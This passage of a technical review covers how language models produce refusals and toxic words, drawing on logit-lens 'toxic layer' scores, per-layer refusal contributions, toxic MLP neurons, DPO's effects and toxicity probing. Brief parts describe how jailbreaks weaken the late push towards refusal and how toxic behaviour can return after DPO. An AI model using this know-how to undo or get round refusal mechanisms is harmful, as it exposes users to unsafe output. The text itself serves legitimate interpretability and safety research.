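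For the same states, the ratio is 1 in all five rows because the target already has the highest logit in the first. A search based on the ratio would therefore pick all the layers, while one based on summed probability would pick the last layers.

The level can be high after a negative increment. If the next layer subtracted 1 from the target's logit, the probability would fall from 0.96 to 0.90, but that layer would still get a higher summed score than any of the first four layers in the table.

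The probability can also rise when a layer adds nothing to the target. If a layer subtracted 2 from each of the 50,000 other tokens while the target stayed at 8, the target's probability would go from 0.06 to 0.31. Real models may do something similar. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) found that the final layers of every model it examined had the highest density of suppression neurons, which lower the probability of particular tokens. These neurons can sharpen a prediction by suppressing competing tokens, or flatten it by reducing confidence in the top token. In some Pythia models, the readings became less certain in the last layers. A late rise for "Sure" could therefore come from a general sharpening that would have raised the probability of any leading token.

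Heimersheim and Nanda discuss the same problem for experiments that swap activations between runs. They recommend measuring the difference between two logits, such as "Sure" minus "Sorry", because it changes roughly in proportion to what each component adds and is unaffected by anything that raises both logits equally. The difference can grow either because "Sure" went up or because "Sorry" went down, so they also advise checking the two tokens separately.

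Probabilities are still useful. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) reports both logits and probabilities, because probabilities show how a token ranks against the whole vocabulary, which affects what the model writes, and distinguish a change specific to that token from one that affects all tokens. Logits reveal components that lower a token's logit, an effect that probabilities can hide when the token's probability is already near zero. The level of an unsafe token's probability is a reasonable guide to when the token becomes likely, but a poor guide to which layer made it likely.

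### The argument and its assumptions

A toxic score shows that late layers amplify unsafe output only if the lens reading is faithful, a high reading after a layer means that the layer contributed to it, and affirmative tokens indicate harm.

Faithfulness is the easiest of these to defend, because most of the layers selected in the two papers are among the last four, where the plain logit lens is most accurate. Accuracy matters because both papers use the model's own output layer with no trained translation, so a constant bias in the lens towards "Sure" at some layer would raise the score there on every prompt. However, the lens is accurate in the last layers because few layers remain that could change the state. The score there is therefore close to the probability of the model's actual output, and is weak evidence of where that output came from.

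The example of equal increments challenges the assumption about contribution. The best reply is that real increments are not equal. When Rana measured them for forbidden words such as "Paris" in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the MLP blocks pushed towards the word at every late layer, and the push grew sharply towards the last layer. A late rise in probability can therefore come from large late increments as well as from the shape of the softmax function. Only measuring the increments directly can separate these two causes, and neither toxic score includes that measurement.

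Whether a layer causes a high level of unsafe tokens or only shows one matters more for some methods than for others. Ouyang and colleagues retrain late layers because they consider those layers mainly responsible for affirmative tokens, so their reasoning depends on the layers having that causal role. Zhao and colleagues use toxic layers only as places where the decoded output should become safe, and they change the weights of other, mostly earlier layers. Their method needs only a high level of unsafe tokens at the toxic layers.

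Zhao and colleagues also found evidence, independent of their score, that late layers matter. They made two minimally edited versions of each of 50 jailbreak prompts, one harmful version that the model refused and one harmless version. In layers 0 to 10, the internal states were similar for all three kinds of prompt. From layer 11 on, the states for the harmless prompts differed from the other two. The states for the jailbreak and refused prompts stayed fairly similar through the middle layers and separated only in the late ones. This suggests that jailbreaks mainly interfere with late processing, but similarity between states does not show whether the late layers raised "Sure", lowered "Sorry" or changed something else.

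The link between affirmative tokens and harm is the weakest of the three. "Please" can open a refusal such as "Please note that I can't help with this", and "course" would normally come second, after "Of". Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of tokens is a limitation, because models respond to them differently. Zhao and colleagues don't use a fixed list, but take the first token of an answer known to be harmful. That token may be an ordinary word such as "Here" or "The", which counts as toxic only because of what followed it.

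This assumption has some support, because the opening of a reply does predict a good deal about the rest. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) looked for replies that begin by complying and then decline, such as an offer to help with creative writing followed by a refusal to write fake reviews. It found only 31 among 8,512 refusals from seven models, which suggests that a refusal is unlikely once a model has opened with "Sure".

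The probability of a particular opening is a less reliable guide. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used the probability of "I can't" as a stand-in for refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. About 88% of the model's refusals began with those words. Their probability predicted refusal with a score of 0.764, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A randomly chosen refused prompt therefore had a higher probability of "I can't" than a randomly chosen answered prompt about three times out of four. The paper measured this probability at the model's output, where the lens adds no error.

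In Llama-2, a spike in the toxic score did not lead to harmful answers. The score spiked at layers 21 to 24 on harmful instructions from AdvBench, but when Ouyang and colleagues tested the unmodified model on AdvBench, its attack success rate was 0%. The lens may have been inaccurate in the middle of the network, the last seven layers may have cancelled a real preference for compliance, or the ten tokens may not have indicated compliance.

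### Harmless words and harmless prompts

A late spike for "Sure" would be stronger evidence that late layers amplify unsafe tokens in particular if other words did not also spike there. Neither paper that introduced a toxic score reports it for harmless tokens, but later work on other models allows a rough comparison.

Rana tracked the lens probability of ordinary answer words such as "Paris" and "nails" in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. The probability stayed near zero through layer 21 and rose in layers 22 to 27. On prompts with an obvious answer and no ban on the word, it ended at about 0.93. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* applied the same kind of lens to the same model and tracked the word "sorry" in 17 refusals. The word never ranked first before layer 22, and by layer 23 it ranked first in all 17. According to the paper, this shows when a refusal word becomes the leading prediction,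 not where the model decides to refuse.

In this model, "Paris" and "sorry" both surface at around layer 22. A researcher who had measured only "Sure" and found a rise there could easily have called layers 22 to 27 toxic, even though the same layers also bring out correct answers and refusals. The late rise seems to come mostly from how this model produces its next token, whatever the token is.

Sudden rises can also come earlier. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) used a trained lens to track the probability of the correct answer's letter in multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. That probability jumped at around layers 15 to 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layers 22 to 25 of 36 in Qwen3-8B. The jump came at the same depth whether or not the model refused the question in open-ended form. A trained lens can predict what later layers will write, so these depths are not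 directly comparable with those from the plain logit lens.

The second missing control is a set of harmless prompts, which would show whether the score for "Sure" rises only after harmful requests. A demonstration in *SDialog* (2025), a toolkit for building and inspecting dialogue agents, shows how different a model's output can be in the two cases. On harmful requests, the model gave the first token "I" an average probability of 0.95, because most of its replies were refusals that began with that word. On harmless requests, the most likely first token was "Here", at 0.26.

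Compliance is harder to track than refusal because a model that declines tends to use one of a few stock phrases, while a model that helps can begin in many ways. A short list of affirmative tokens will miss many of these openings. For example, the ten tokens that Ouyang and colleagues chose do not include "Here". This may be why the studies that measure increments mostly track refusal tokens.

### Measuring what each layer adds

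An early example comes from research on vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, wanted to know where such models begin to refuse toxic text. They compared the lens probabilities P(w, ℓ) of each token w after successive layers:

D(w, ℓ) = log( P(w, ℓ) / P(w, ℓ−1) )

They then found the first layer where the token with the largest D was an apology word, such as "sorry" or "apologize". They took this to be the layer where the safety mechanism switches on.

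Although D uses probabilities, this rule avoids the problem with equal increments. The logarithm of a token's probability is its logit minus a term that is the same for every token. That term drops out when Xu and colleagues rank tokens by D, so the top-ranked token is the one whose logit grew most. In the example with 50,000 other tokens, the target's D falls from about 1.9 to 0.2 over the four steps between a logit of 6 and a logit of 14, but it is the largest at every step. If the target were "sorry", the rule would return the first layer it examined, whereas summed probability would identify the last few.

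The rule has a different weakness because it ignores how likely the token is. A "sorry" word whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in ten million has a D of 4.6, higher than the 2.2 for a token that rises from 0.1 to 0.9. At the first layer where "sorry" leads, the model may therefore still be nowhere near refusing. The rule is also sensitive to noise in early layers, where lens readings are least reliable.

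The set-up may also have affected the result. Xu and colleagues told the models to reply "Sorry but I cannot..." if the input was toxic, and they analysed only inputs that the models refused. The prompt therefore already contained the word "sorry", and Rana's experiments show that naming a word can sometimes raise its probability even when the instruction forbids it. Running the same instruction with harmless inputs would show how much of the growth in "sorry" depends on toxic content. Xu and colleagues did run a causal check, in which blocking attention to the toxic words disrupted refusals most at the layers they had found.

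Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, supply all of the controls that the toxic scores lack. They start from a refusal score for a state, which compares a set of refusal tokens with a set of compliance tokens:

R(h) = log( sum of exp(logit) over refusal tokens ) − log( sum of exp(logit) over compliance tokens )

They calculate R before and after each attention or MLP block, and the difference is the block's contribution. In the toy model with only "Sorry" and "Sure" in these sets, a layer that changes their logits from 2 and 1 to 1 and 3 changes R from 2 − 1 = 1 to 1 − 3 = −2, a contribution of −3. They then subtract the average contribution on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones, so a block that pushes towards "Sure" equally on both scores zero.

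They applied this to 18 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In every instruction-tuned model, the MLP blocks together contributed more to refusal on harmful prompts than the attention blocks did. The largest contributions came near the end of the network. The last quarter of the layers accounted for 23% of the positive MLP contributions in the median base model, about what an even spread would give, and 64% in the median instruction-tuned model.

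The control for harmless tokens used 16 other sets of words, matched to the refusal words. In base models, the MLP blocks wrote 1.1 times as much towards the refusal words as towards a typical control set. In instruction-tuned models, they wrote 4.2 times as much. Late layers therefore do more than increase the lead of whichever token is already ahead, at least for refusals.

This is good evidence that some late blocks make large, selective contributions, so softmax cannot fully explain late rises. But on harmful prompts, the late MLP blocks of these models mostly push towards refusal, which is the opposite of what the idea of toxic layers suggests. Weng and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks leave the model's recognition of harm fairly strong but weaken its push towards refusal. A model can thus give a harmful answer because a late push towards "Sorry" is missing, even if no layer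 pushes unusually hard towards "Sure".

To compare base and instruction-tuned models, Weng and colleagues measured the base models at the last token of the prompt, but gave the instruction-tuned models a chat format and measured them just before the answer. They repeated the test on six pairs, using the same input and position for both models. The MLP blocks again wrote more refusal after instruction tuning in all six pairs, but the distribution over layers varied from model to model. The shift towards late layers is therefore less certain than the increase in strength.

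The position in the text also matters, because a layer that looks inactive at one token may contribute heavily at another. In six Qwen models that reason before they answer, the MLP blocks wrote little refusal during the reasoning, but the total over all layers jumped to a median of 16.8 at the start of the answer.

These measurements all use output tokens to define refusal. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) used a refusal direction inside the network and measured how much each block up to a chosen layer contributed to it. The MLP contributions were smaller than those of the attention blocks and spread over many layers. The two results are compatible, because a direction read at an intermediate layer leaves out everything that later blocks do, and a direction that marks refusal inside the network may not be the one that raises the logit of "Sorry".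 A claim that a block "writes refusal" is therefore incomplete without the direction used and the depth of the measurement.

Correct increments can still be misleading. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) reports increments for refusal tokens in Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer mixture-of-experts model for English and Indian languages. Every layer except the first has a set of expert sub-networks instead of a single MLP block. The experts in the second-to-last layer contributed −3.0 logits, those in the last layer +2.5, and the attention block in the last layer −2.0. Someone who looked only at the largest positive term would conclude that the last layer promotes refusal, although its two blocks nearly cancel.

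They then used a gradient-based estimate, which also includes a block's effect through later layers. By this measure, the last layer's experts contributed +9.5 and its attention −8.9, and every other layer was close to zero, including the one that had contributed −3.0. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a second mixture-of-experts model, the increments from attention were close to zero everywhere. But by the gradient estimate, an attention block at layer 40 opposed refusal (−10.2) as strongly as the experts at layer 47 promoted it (+10.2). That attention block hardly changes the refusal logit directly, so it most likely works by changing what later layers write.

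## MLP blocks that promote toxic words

The logit that an MLP block adds to a token is a sum with one term for each neuron in the block, so researchers can look for the neurons that raise the logits of toxic words. In January 2024, Lee and colleagues reported that some of GPT-2 medium's 98,304 MLP neurons promote swearwords and insults, and concluded that preference training makes the model less toxic by keeping those neurons from firing. Later work found similar neurons in newer models, but also found that such neurons account for less than half of the training's effect.

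### What one neuron adds

A neuron has a key vector k(i), which determines how strongly it fires, and a value vector v(i), which it adds to the residual stream. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write the block's output as a weighted sum:

m(ℓ) = sum over neurons i of c(i) v(i), where c(i) = f( k(i) · x )

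Here x is the block's input and f is the activation function, which in GPT-2 is GELU. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero or slightly less. Only the coefficient c(i) depends on the text.

Multiplying a value vector by the unembedding gives a score u(w) · v(i) for every token w. This is the logit lens applied to a weight instead of a state, and it needs no input text. The highest-scoring tokens are those the neuron promotes when its coefficient is positive. If P(w) is the lens probability of w before the neuron writes, then, leaving normalisation aside, the probability afterwards is

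P′(w) = P(w) × exp( c(i) u(w) · v(i) ) / Z

where Z is the same for every token and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a value vector scores 2 for one swearword and 0 for everything else, and the swearword starts at 1%. A coefficient of 1 raises it to 6.9%, and a coefficient of 0.1 to 1.2%. A coefficient of −0.1 lowers it to 0.8%, so a neuron with a toxic value vector can also make toxic words less likely.

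To test whether these token lists are meaningful, Geva and colleagues asked graduate students to look for themes among the top 30 tokens of 120 value vectors from the smallest GPT-2. About 37% of the tokens fitted a theme, such as drinks or relative pronouns, compared with 16% for random vectors of similar size. For the output of a whole block, only 12% fitted a theme once punctuation and very common words were excluded, so single neurons are easier to interpret than their sum. Because most top tokens of value vectors fitted no theme, a vector whose top tokens are all swearwords is unusual.

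They also found that MLP blocks mostly work by promoting tokens. When a block in GPT-2 medium made the model's eventual answer the top-ranked token, the ten largest neuron contributions raised that token's logit by an average of 1.3 each. When a token lost the top rank, the ten largest contributions to its logit averaged 0.1, which suggests that other tokens overtook it. In the last two layers, however, some neurons sharply lowered the top-ranked token's logit.

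They used this to reduce toxicity by picking ten value vectors that promote words such as "safe" and "thank" and fixing their coefficients at 3. On 1,225 prompts that tend to draw very toxic text from language models, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. Ten vectors chosen by an automatic toxicity score reduced the share only to 52.7%. A handful of neurons can thus change how toxic the output is, but activating neurons that promote polite words doesn't show which neurons promote toxic ones.

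### Toxic value vectors in GPT-2 medium

Lee and colleagues looked for those neurons with a probe. They averaged the residual stream after the last layer over all positions in each comment, then trained a linear classifier on these averages for 561,808 Jigsaw comments labeled for toxicity. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. That accuracy may be less impressive than it sounds, because toxic comments are rare in such data. In *Redefining Experts*, Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues (2025) count 6,090 toxic comments among the 63,978 in their Jigsaw sample, so a classifier that always answered "harmless" would be right 90% of the time on that sample.

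The trained probe is a single direction in the residual stream. Lee and colleagues compared it with every value vector in the model by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, and kept the 128 closest. The closest, in layer 19, promotes swearwords along with "garbage" and "trash". Another, in layer 12, promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and one in layer 16 promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward". They then applied singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the main directions shared by a set of vectors, to these 128. The first direction promoted mostly swearwords and insults, and the next two promoted sexual words.

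The logit-lens curve shows the average lens probability of one swearword after every attention block and every MLP block, over 295 prompts after which GPT-2 medium produces that word. The steepest rises all came at MLP blocks. A steep rise in probability can come from an ordinary increase in the logit, so the curve is weak evidence about which layers matter most. It is better evidence that MLP blocks matter more than attention blocks, because the two blocks in a layer start from similar probabilities. The pattern is probably not specific to toxicity, since Rana found that MLP blocks also make most of the late-layer contribution to predicting harmless words such as "Paris".

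Lee and colleagues next tested whether the toxic directions control the output. They subtracted a multiple of one direction at a time from the residual stream at the last layer while the model continued 1,199 provocative prompts. The average Perspective toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.305 with the layer 19 value vector, to 0.268 with the first SVD direction, and to 0.245 with the probe. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to about 23.5. After "You are such a piece of", the most likely next word changed from a swearword to "work".

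Subtracting the directions at the end cancels toxic content regardless of which component added it. The test is therefore evidence that the directions represent toxic content, but it doesn't show how much of the toxic output comes from the 128 neurons.

### What preference training changes

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one preferred (y+) and one rejected (y−). For each pair, the loss is

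loss = −log σ( β log[ π(y+) / π₀(y+) ] − β log[ π(y−) / π₀(y−) ] )

Here π is a continuation's probability under the model in training, π₀ is its probability under a frozen copy of the original model, σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the preferred text gains probability relative to the rejected text, with both measured against the original model.

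Lee and colleagues built 24,576 pairs of continuations from Wikipedia prompts. GPT-2 wrote the preferred continuations without steering. The toxic ones came from a method that steers generation towards what a classifier detects, with their own probe as the classifier. DPO therefore trained the model against the same direction they later used to explain the result. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs and lowered the toxicity score to 0.208, below what any of the subtractions achieved, at a similar perplexity.

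Training barely changed the weights. Every part of the trained model, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its counterpart in the original model. But the toxic value vectors' coefficients fell on toxic prompts.

Lee and colleagues traced how DPO keeps a toxic neuron in layer 19 from firing. The neuron fires when its key vector and the block's input point in similar directions. DPO shifts that input by nearly the same vector on every prompt, moving it out of the region where the neuron fires. Much of the shift comes from tiny changes to value vectors in earlier layers. Most of those changes point opposite to the shift, but the neurons concerned are mostly inactive, and GELU gives an inactive neuron a slightly negative coefficient, so the changes enter the residual stream with their signs reversed.

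Because the toxic value vectors are still in the weights, the toxic behaviour can return after training.

In a more recent paper, *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, Sasaki and Sato (2026) describe the weight changes differently. They argue that DPO's updates are sparse, partly because the preferred and rejected texts push many weights in opposite directions and the effects cancel. Their experiments on GPT-2 and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters support this. Both descriptions can be true, since changing a few weights in each layer would still shift the residual stream that feeds into every later neuron.

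### How much the toxic neurons explain

If DPO works by stopping toxic neurons from firing, silencing them in the original model should have about the same effect. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) tested this on GPT-2 medium with the same probe and prompts, ranking neurons by how closely their value vectors matched the probe.

| Change to GPT-2 medium | Toxicity score | Perplexity |
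|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Set the 200 most toxic neurons to zero | 0.405 | 22.4 |
| Set the 1,000 most toxic neurons to zero | 0.436 | 27.3 |
| Set the 200 most toxic neurons with positive coefficients to zero | 0.366 | 21.8 |
| Set the 1,000 most toxic neurons with positive coefficients to zero | 0.320 | 30.0 |
| Give the toxic neurons that DPO dampened their post-DPO coefficients | 0.335 | 21.7 |
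| DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |

Silencing 1,000 neurons reduced toxicity less than silencing 200 because many toxic neurons have slightly negative coefficients. These neurons were subtracting toxic content, and setting their coefficients to zero removed that effect.

Copying the post-DPO coefficients gives the fairest comparison, because it changes the toxic neurons exactly as much as the training did on average. This lowers the score by 0.118, which is 48% of the 0.245 reduction from DPO.

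Yang and colleagues also measured each neuron's share directly. If t is the probe direction scaled to length 1, neuron i's contribution to the reduction is

r(i) = [ c(i) v(i) before DPO − c(i) v(i) after DPO ] · t

Toxic neurons that fired less accounted for 31.8% of the total reduction in toxicity. Another 37.3% came from anti-toxic neurons, whose value vectors point away from toxicity, when their coefficients became less negative. A negative coefficient on such a vector adds toxicity, so moving it closer to zero reduces toxicity. The other 30.9% came from toxic neurons whose coefficients became more negative and from anti-toxic neurons that fired more.

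These percentages are shares of a gross reduction of 48.0 units, which counts only the neurons that became less toxic. The remaining neurons became more toxic and cancelled 40.8 of those units, leaving a net reduction of 7.2. The dampened toxic neurons account for about 15 units, twice the net change, so 31.8% is not the share of DPO's benefit that would be lost without them. Copying coefficients and scoring the text is a better way to estimate that share.

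By that test, the neuron groups reduce toxicity together. Copying post-DPO coefficients for the toxic neurons that fired less and the anti-toxic neurons that became less negative brought the score to 0.239. Copying them for all four groups brought it to 0.114, well below DPO's own score, probably because this leaves out the neurons that DPO made more toxic. It also lowered the F1 score, which measures how many words the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences share with the real ones, from 0.193 to 0.171, a decline that perplexity did not reflect.

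The paper's later version, retitled *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, adds Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. It estimates that toxic neurons account for 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model. It counts a neuron as toxic only if a toxic word is among its top ten tokens, which partly explains the lower figures. All the estimates are below half. In all four models, the change in a neuron's coefficient had almost no correlation with the toxicity of its value vector (0.004 at most), and 42% to 48% of neurons moved towards toxicity.

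The reduction tended to grow towards the later layers, which seems to fit the idea that late layers amplify toxic words. Yang and colleagues warn that their method may partly explain this trend, because they trained the probes on the last layer.

### Detecting toxicity and producing it

A neuron that fires on toxic text may detect toxicity without promoting any toxic word. Several methods ignore this difference and suppress any neuron whose activity distinguishes toxic from harmless text better than chance, which they call an "expert". Shaik and colleagues argue that this reduces a model's tendency to write toxic text but also damages its ability to understand it.

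Most of the expert neurons in Llama-3.1 are only slightly better than chance at telling toxic from harmless text. Of all the model's neurons, 18.6% scored above 0.50, which is chance, but only 7.1% scored above 0.55. Setting the experts in LLaMA-2-7B to zero eliminated toxic continuations but raised perplexity from 6.2 to more than 43,000, which means the model was producing gibberish.

Their alternative, EigenShift, leaves every layer alone and edits the unembedding. SVD splits that matrix into components, so the logits for a final state h become

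logits = sum over components j of s(j) × ( q(j) · h ) × p(j)

Here q(j) is a direction in the residual stream, s(j) is the component's strength, and p(j) holds one score per token. For each component, Shaik and colleagues compare the average of q(j) · h just before toxic tokens with its average just before harmless ones. They then multiply the strengths of the components with the largest difference by a factor below 1.

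EigenShift reduced the share of toxic continuations in LLaMA-2-7B from 11.1% to 4.7%, while perplexity rose from 6.2 to 9.8. AurA, which dampens neurons according to how well they detect toxicity, lowered the share further, to 3.6%, but raised perplexity to 19.3. EigenShift had little effect on GPT-2 XL, where the share fell from 8.8% to 8.0%. In LLaMA-70B, the largest model tested, it fell from 11.2% to 5.5%, and perplexity hardly changed.

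The 58% cut required setting 1,024 components to zero, a quarter of the model's 4,096. Smaller edits look less convincing:

| Components changed in LLaMA-2-7B | Strength multiplied by | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.1% | 6.23 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 9.3% | 6.23 |
| 5 | 0 | 9.4% | 6.24 |
| 410 | 0 | 9.2% | 6.75 |
| 1,024 | 0.5 | 7.3% | 6.76 |
| 1,024 | 0 | 4.7% | 9.84 |

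Weakening five components by 10% appears to reduce toxicity as much as deleting 410 components. An effect that doesn't grow with the size of the edit probably has another cause, such as a difference in how the runs were sampled or scored. If the true starting toxicity was closer to 9.4%, the largest edit cut it by about half.

The evidence also only partly separates detecting toxic text from producing it. In models with a separate input embedding, editing the unembedding can't affect how the layers process a given text, so they still detect whatever they detected before. But toxic words often follow other toxic text, so a component that is more active just before toxic words could be detecting the earlier text. And because every layer's output passes through the unembedding, an edit there doesn't show which layer wrote the toxic content.

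### Newer models

The MLP blocks in Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models differ from GPT-2's. They have a second set of input vectors g(i), and the coefficient is a product:

c(i) = f( k(i) · x ) × ( g(i) · x )

The second factor can be positive or negative, so a coefficient can be strongly negative, whereas GELU's output falls only slightly below zero. In the three newer models that Yang and colleagues studied, half the coefficients were negative on average. The tokens at the bottom of a value vector's list therefore matter as much as those at the top.

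In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) report that some of the value vectors their probe rated least toxic in Qwen3-0.6B promote swearwords when the coefficient is negative. Setting the 500 most toxic value vectors to zero reduced the toxicity score by only 0.04 in this model and 0.08 in GPT-2 medium. They conclude that combinations of the remaining vectors can reproduce the toxic content.

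The depth of toxic neurons varies between models. According to Yang and colleagues, the value vector closest to the probe is in layer 25 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 22 of 32 in Mistral-7B, but in layer 4 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B, where it promotes insults such as "idiot" and "moron". For each layer, Duan and colleagues computed the main direction in which the MLP's output differs between toxic and harmless sentences. In the 28-layer Qwen3-0.6B, the directions at layers 21 and 22 decode to swearwords. The direction at the last layer decodes to words such as "Conference" and "Broadcasting", although the lens should be most reliable there.

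Because the toxic content is so spread out, newer methods make broad changes. Yang and colleagues selected the 55% of a model's neurons whose value vectors best matched the probe, then changed each neuron's coefficient by 1% in the direction that reduced its toxic contribution.

| Model | Toxicity, unmodified | Toxicity, DPO | Toxicity, 1% edit | F1, unmodified | F1, 1% edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
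| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.193 | 0.183 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.225 | 0.196 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.216 | 0.231 | 0.210 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.221 | 0.125 | 0.231 | 0.202 |

The edit matched or beat DPO on toxicity in every model without any training, but it lowered F1, which DPO left nearly unchanged. Such a large effect from 1% changes is surprising, but it may occur because the neurons' contributions mostly cancel. Small changes in the same direction across tens of thousands of neurons would then add up to a large change compared with their net contribution.

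Other methods remove toxic directions from the weights. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024) does this one layer at a time, using pairs of toxic and harmless text. The method reduced toxicity in GPT-2 with as few as 50 pairs and also worked on Mistral-7B. Mislabelling half the pairs made almost no difference to its results, whereas DPO performed worse. This is probably because the method finds the line along which toxic and harmless texts differ, and swapping the labels in a pair only reverses the sign of that difference.

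Duan and colleagues argue that estimates from a single layer are too noisy. Their method, GLOSS, combines the directions from all layers, keeps those that decode to words on a list of bad words, and removes the space they span from the MLP output weights. On RealToxicityPrompts, the average score from Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, fell from 0.452 to 0.253 in the base version of Qwen3-8B and from 0.427 to 0.245 in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing a random space of the same size left the scores at 0.462 and 0.413, so the reduction depends on which directions are removed. However, GLOSS is not clearly better than simpler methods, since Self-Examination, which has a model check its own text for harm, reached 0.243 and 0.248 on the same models without changing the weights.

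*SGM* (2025) applies neuron suppression to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes images as well as text. It selects individual neurons by how well their activity detects toxicity and dampens them. When the edit was calibrated on image and text examples, the model kept 92.9% of its score on a general test of image understanding, compared with 78.7% for a version of AurA calibrated on text alone.

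## Layers that recognise harm and layers that produce it

Lee and colleagues found neurons that promote toxic words in the middle and upper layers of GPT-2 medium. By contrast, *Aligned Probing* (Waldis, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models hold the most information about toxicity in their lower layers. One team traced refusals to early layers, and another traced them to a block in the middle. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the methods measure different things. A state may contain information about harm at one depth, refusal may depend on a layer at another, and a state may favour an unsafe output at a third.

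### A refusal in three steps

Take the earlier toy model whose state has three numbers: the logit of "Sorry", the logit of "Sure" and a mark for harmful requests that the unembedding ignores. With three layers, and leaving normalisation aside, the states might develop like this:

| Layer | What the layer does | State, harmful request | State, harmless request | Distance between the states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
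| Start | – | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | Marks a harmful request | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | Triples the mark | (0, 1, 3) | (0, 1, 0) | 3 |
| 3 | Adds the mark to "Sorry" | (3, 1, 3) | (0, 1, 0) | 4.2 |

A probe can distinguish the two requests from layer 1 onwards, but the logit lens ranks "Sure" above "Sorry" until layer 3. Removing layer 1 or layer 3 makes the model comply with the harmful request, while removing layer 2 makes "Sure" and "Sorry" tie. The states are furthest apart after layer 3.

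A researcher could therefore place "harm" in layer 1, in layer 3 or in the whole network, depending on the method. But this model refuses, and none of its layers raises the score for "Sure", so finding where a model represents harm doesn't show that any layer amplifies unsafe output.

### Toxicity is easiest to read in the lower layers

Waldis and colleagues studied more than 20 OLMo, Llama, Mistral and Aya models. They gave the models about 22,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and sampled 25 continuations of each. They then used Perspective to score the continuations for general toxicity, profanity, insults, threats, identity attacks and sexually explicit language.

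At every layer, they averaged the states over all the prompt tokens and, separately, over all the continuation tokens. They then trained linear probes to predict a toxicity score from each average, in more than 100,000 runs. They measured how much information a layer holds by the correlation between the predicted and actual scores. The table gives the highest correlation at any layer, averaged over six base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

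| States that the probe reads | Score that it predicts | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Toxicity of the prompt | 0.83 |
| Continuation | Toxicity of the prompt | 0.73 |
| Continuation | Toxicity of the continuation | 0.72 |
| Prompt | Highest toxicity among the 25 continuations | 0.67 |

The correlations peaked in the first third of the layers and then declined. Probes trained on shuffled scores did much worse, so the real probes were not just memorising their training data.

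Part of this early information may just be about which words the text contains. A state near the bottom of the network still largely represents the token at its own position, so an average over positions is close to a list of the words in the text. A probe could predict much of Perspective's score by detecting swearwords in that list. The results for the narrower categories fit this explanation. Information about identity attacks, which depend more on context, peaked at about layer 7, higher than information about sexually explicit language, which depends heavily on single words.

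To reconcile the early peak with the late neurons that Lee and colleagues found, Waldis and colleagues suggest that lower layers compute rich information about the text and upper layers turn it into words. Lee and colleagues looked for vectors that raise the logits of toxic words, so they would find where the model turns information into words, regardless of where it computes that information.

### Do less toxic models hold more information about toxicity?

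Waldis and colleagues also compared models with one another, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models. Models whose states held more information about a prompt's toxicity during generation tended to write less toxic continuations of toxic prompts (a correlation of −0.89).

Instruction tuning could account for much of this correlation. The six base models all have toxicity scores between 0.58 and 0.63 on toxic prompts, while the instruction-tuned versions average 0.33. Instruction tuning also increased the information about the prompt's toxicity. The comparison is therefore largely between two groups of models, and tuning may have changed both quantities without one causing the other.

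Two other results in the paper complicate the conclusion. In versions of Llama-2, Llama-3 and Aya-23 that DPO had made less toxic, Waldis and colleagues' probes found less information about toxicity at every layer, with the largest loss in the upper ones. They even found less information about the number of words in the prompt. Across the six kinds of toxicity, the relationship is reversed. Base models wrote more of the kinds that their states encoded most strongly, with correlations of up to 0.81. Swearwords, for example, are easy to detect and to repeat.

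Researchers tested for causation by skipping one layer at a time in the base version of OLMo, from layer 2 to layer 10, and letting the model continue the prompts. Toxicity rose by 2.0 points on average and by 6.2 points when layer 7 was skipped, apparently on a scale of 0 to 100. The largest rise in profanity was 16 points, while threats increased only slightly.

This is some evidence that early layers help keep toxicity out of the output, but it doesn't isolate the effect of their information about toxicity. Skipping a layer also removes whatever it contributes to grammar and meaning, and it leaves in place the information about toxicity that earlier layers have already added. Waldis and colleagues tested only layers where that information is strong, so the experiment cannot show whether skipping a layer with less of it would have had the same effect.

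The direction of the effect still matters when choosing "toxic layers" to suppress. Layer 7 holds a lot of information about toxicity, so a search that selected layers by probe accuracy would have picked it, but removing it made the model more toxic.

### Base models can separate harmful requests too

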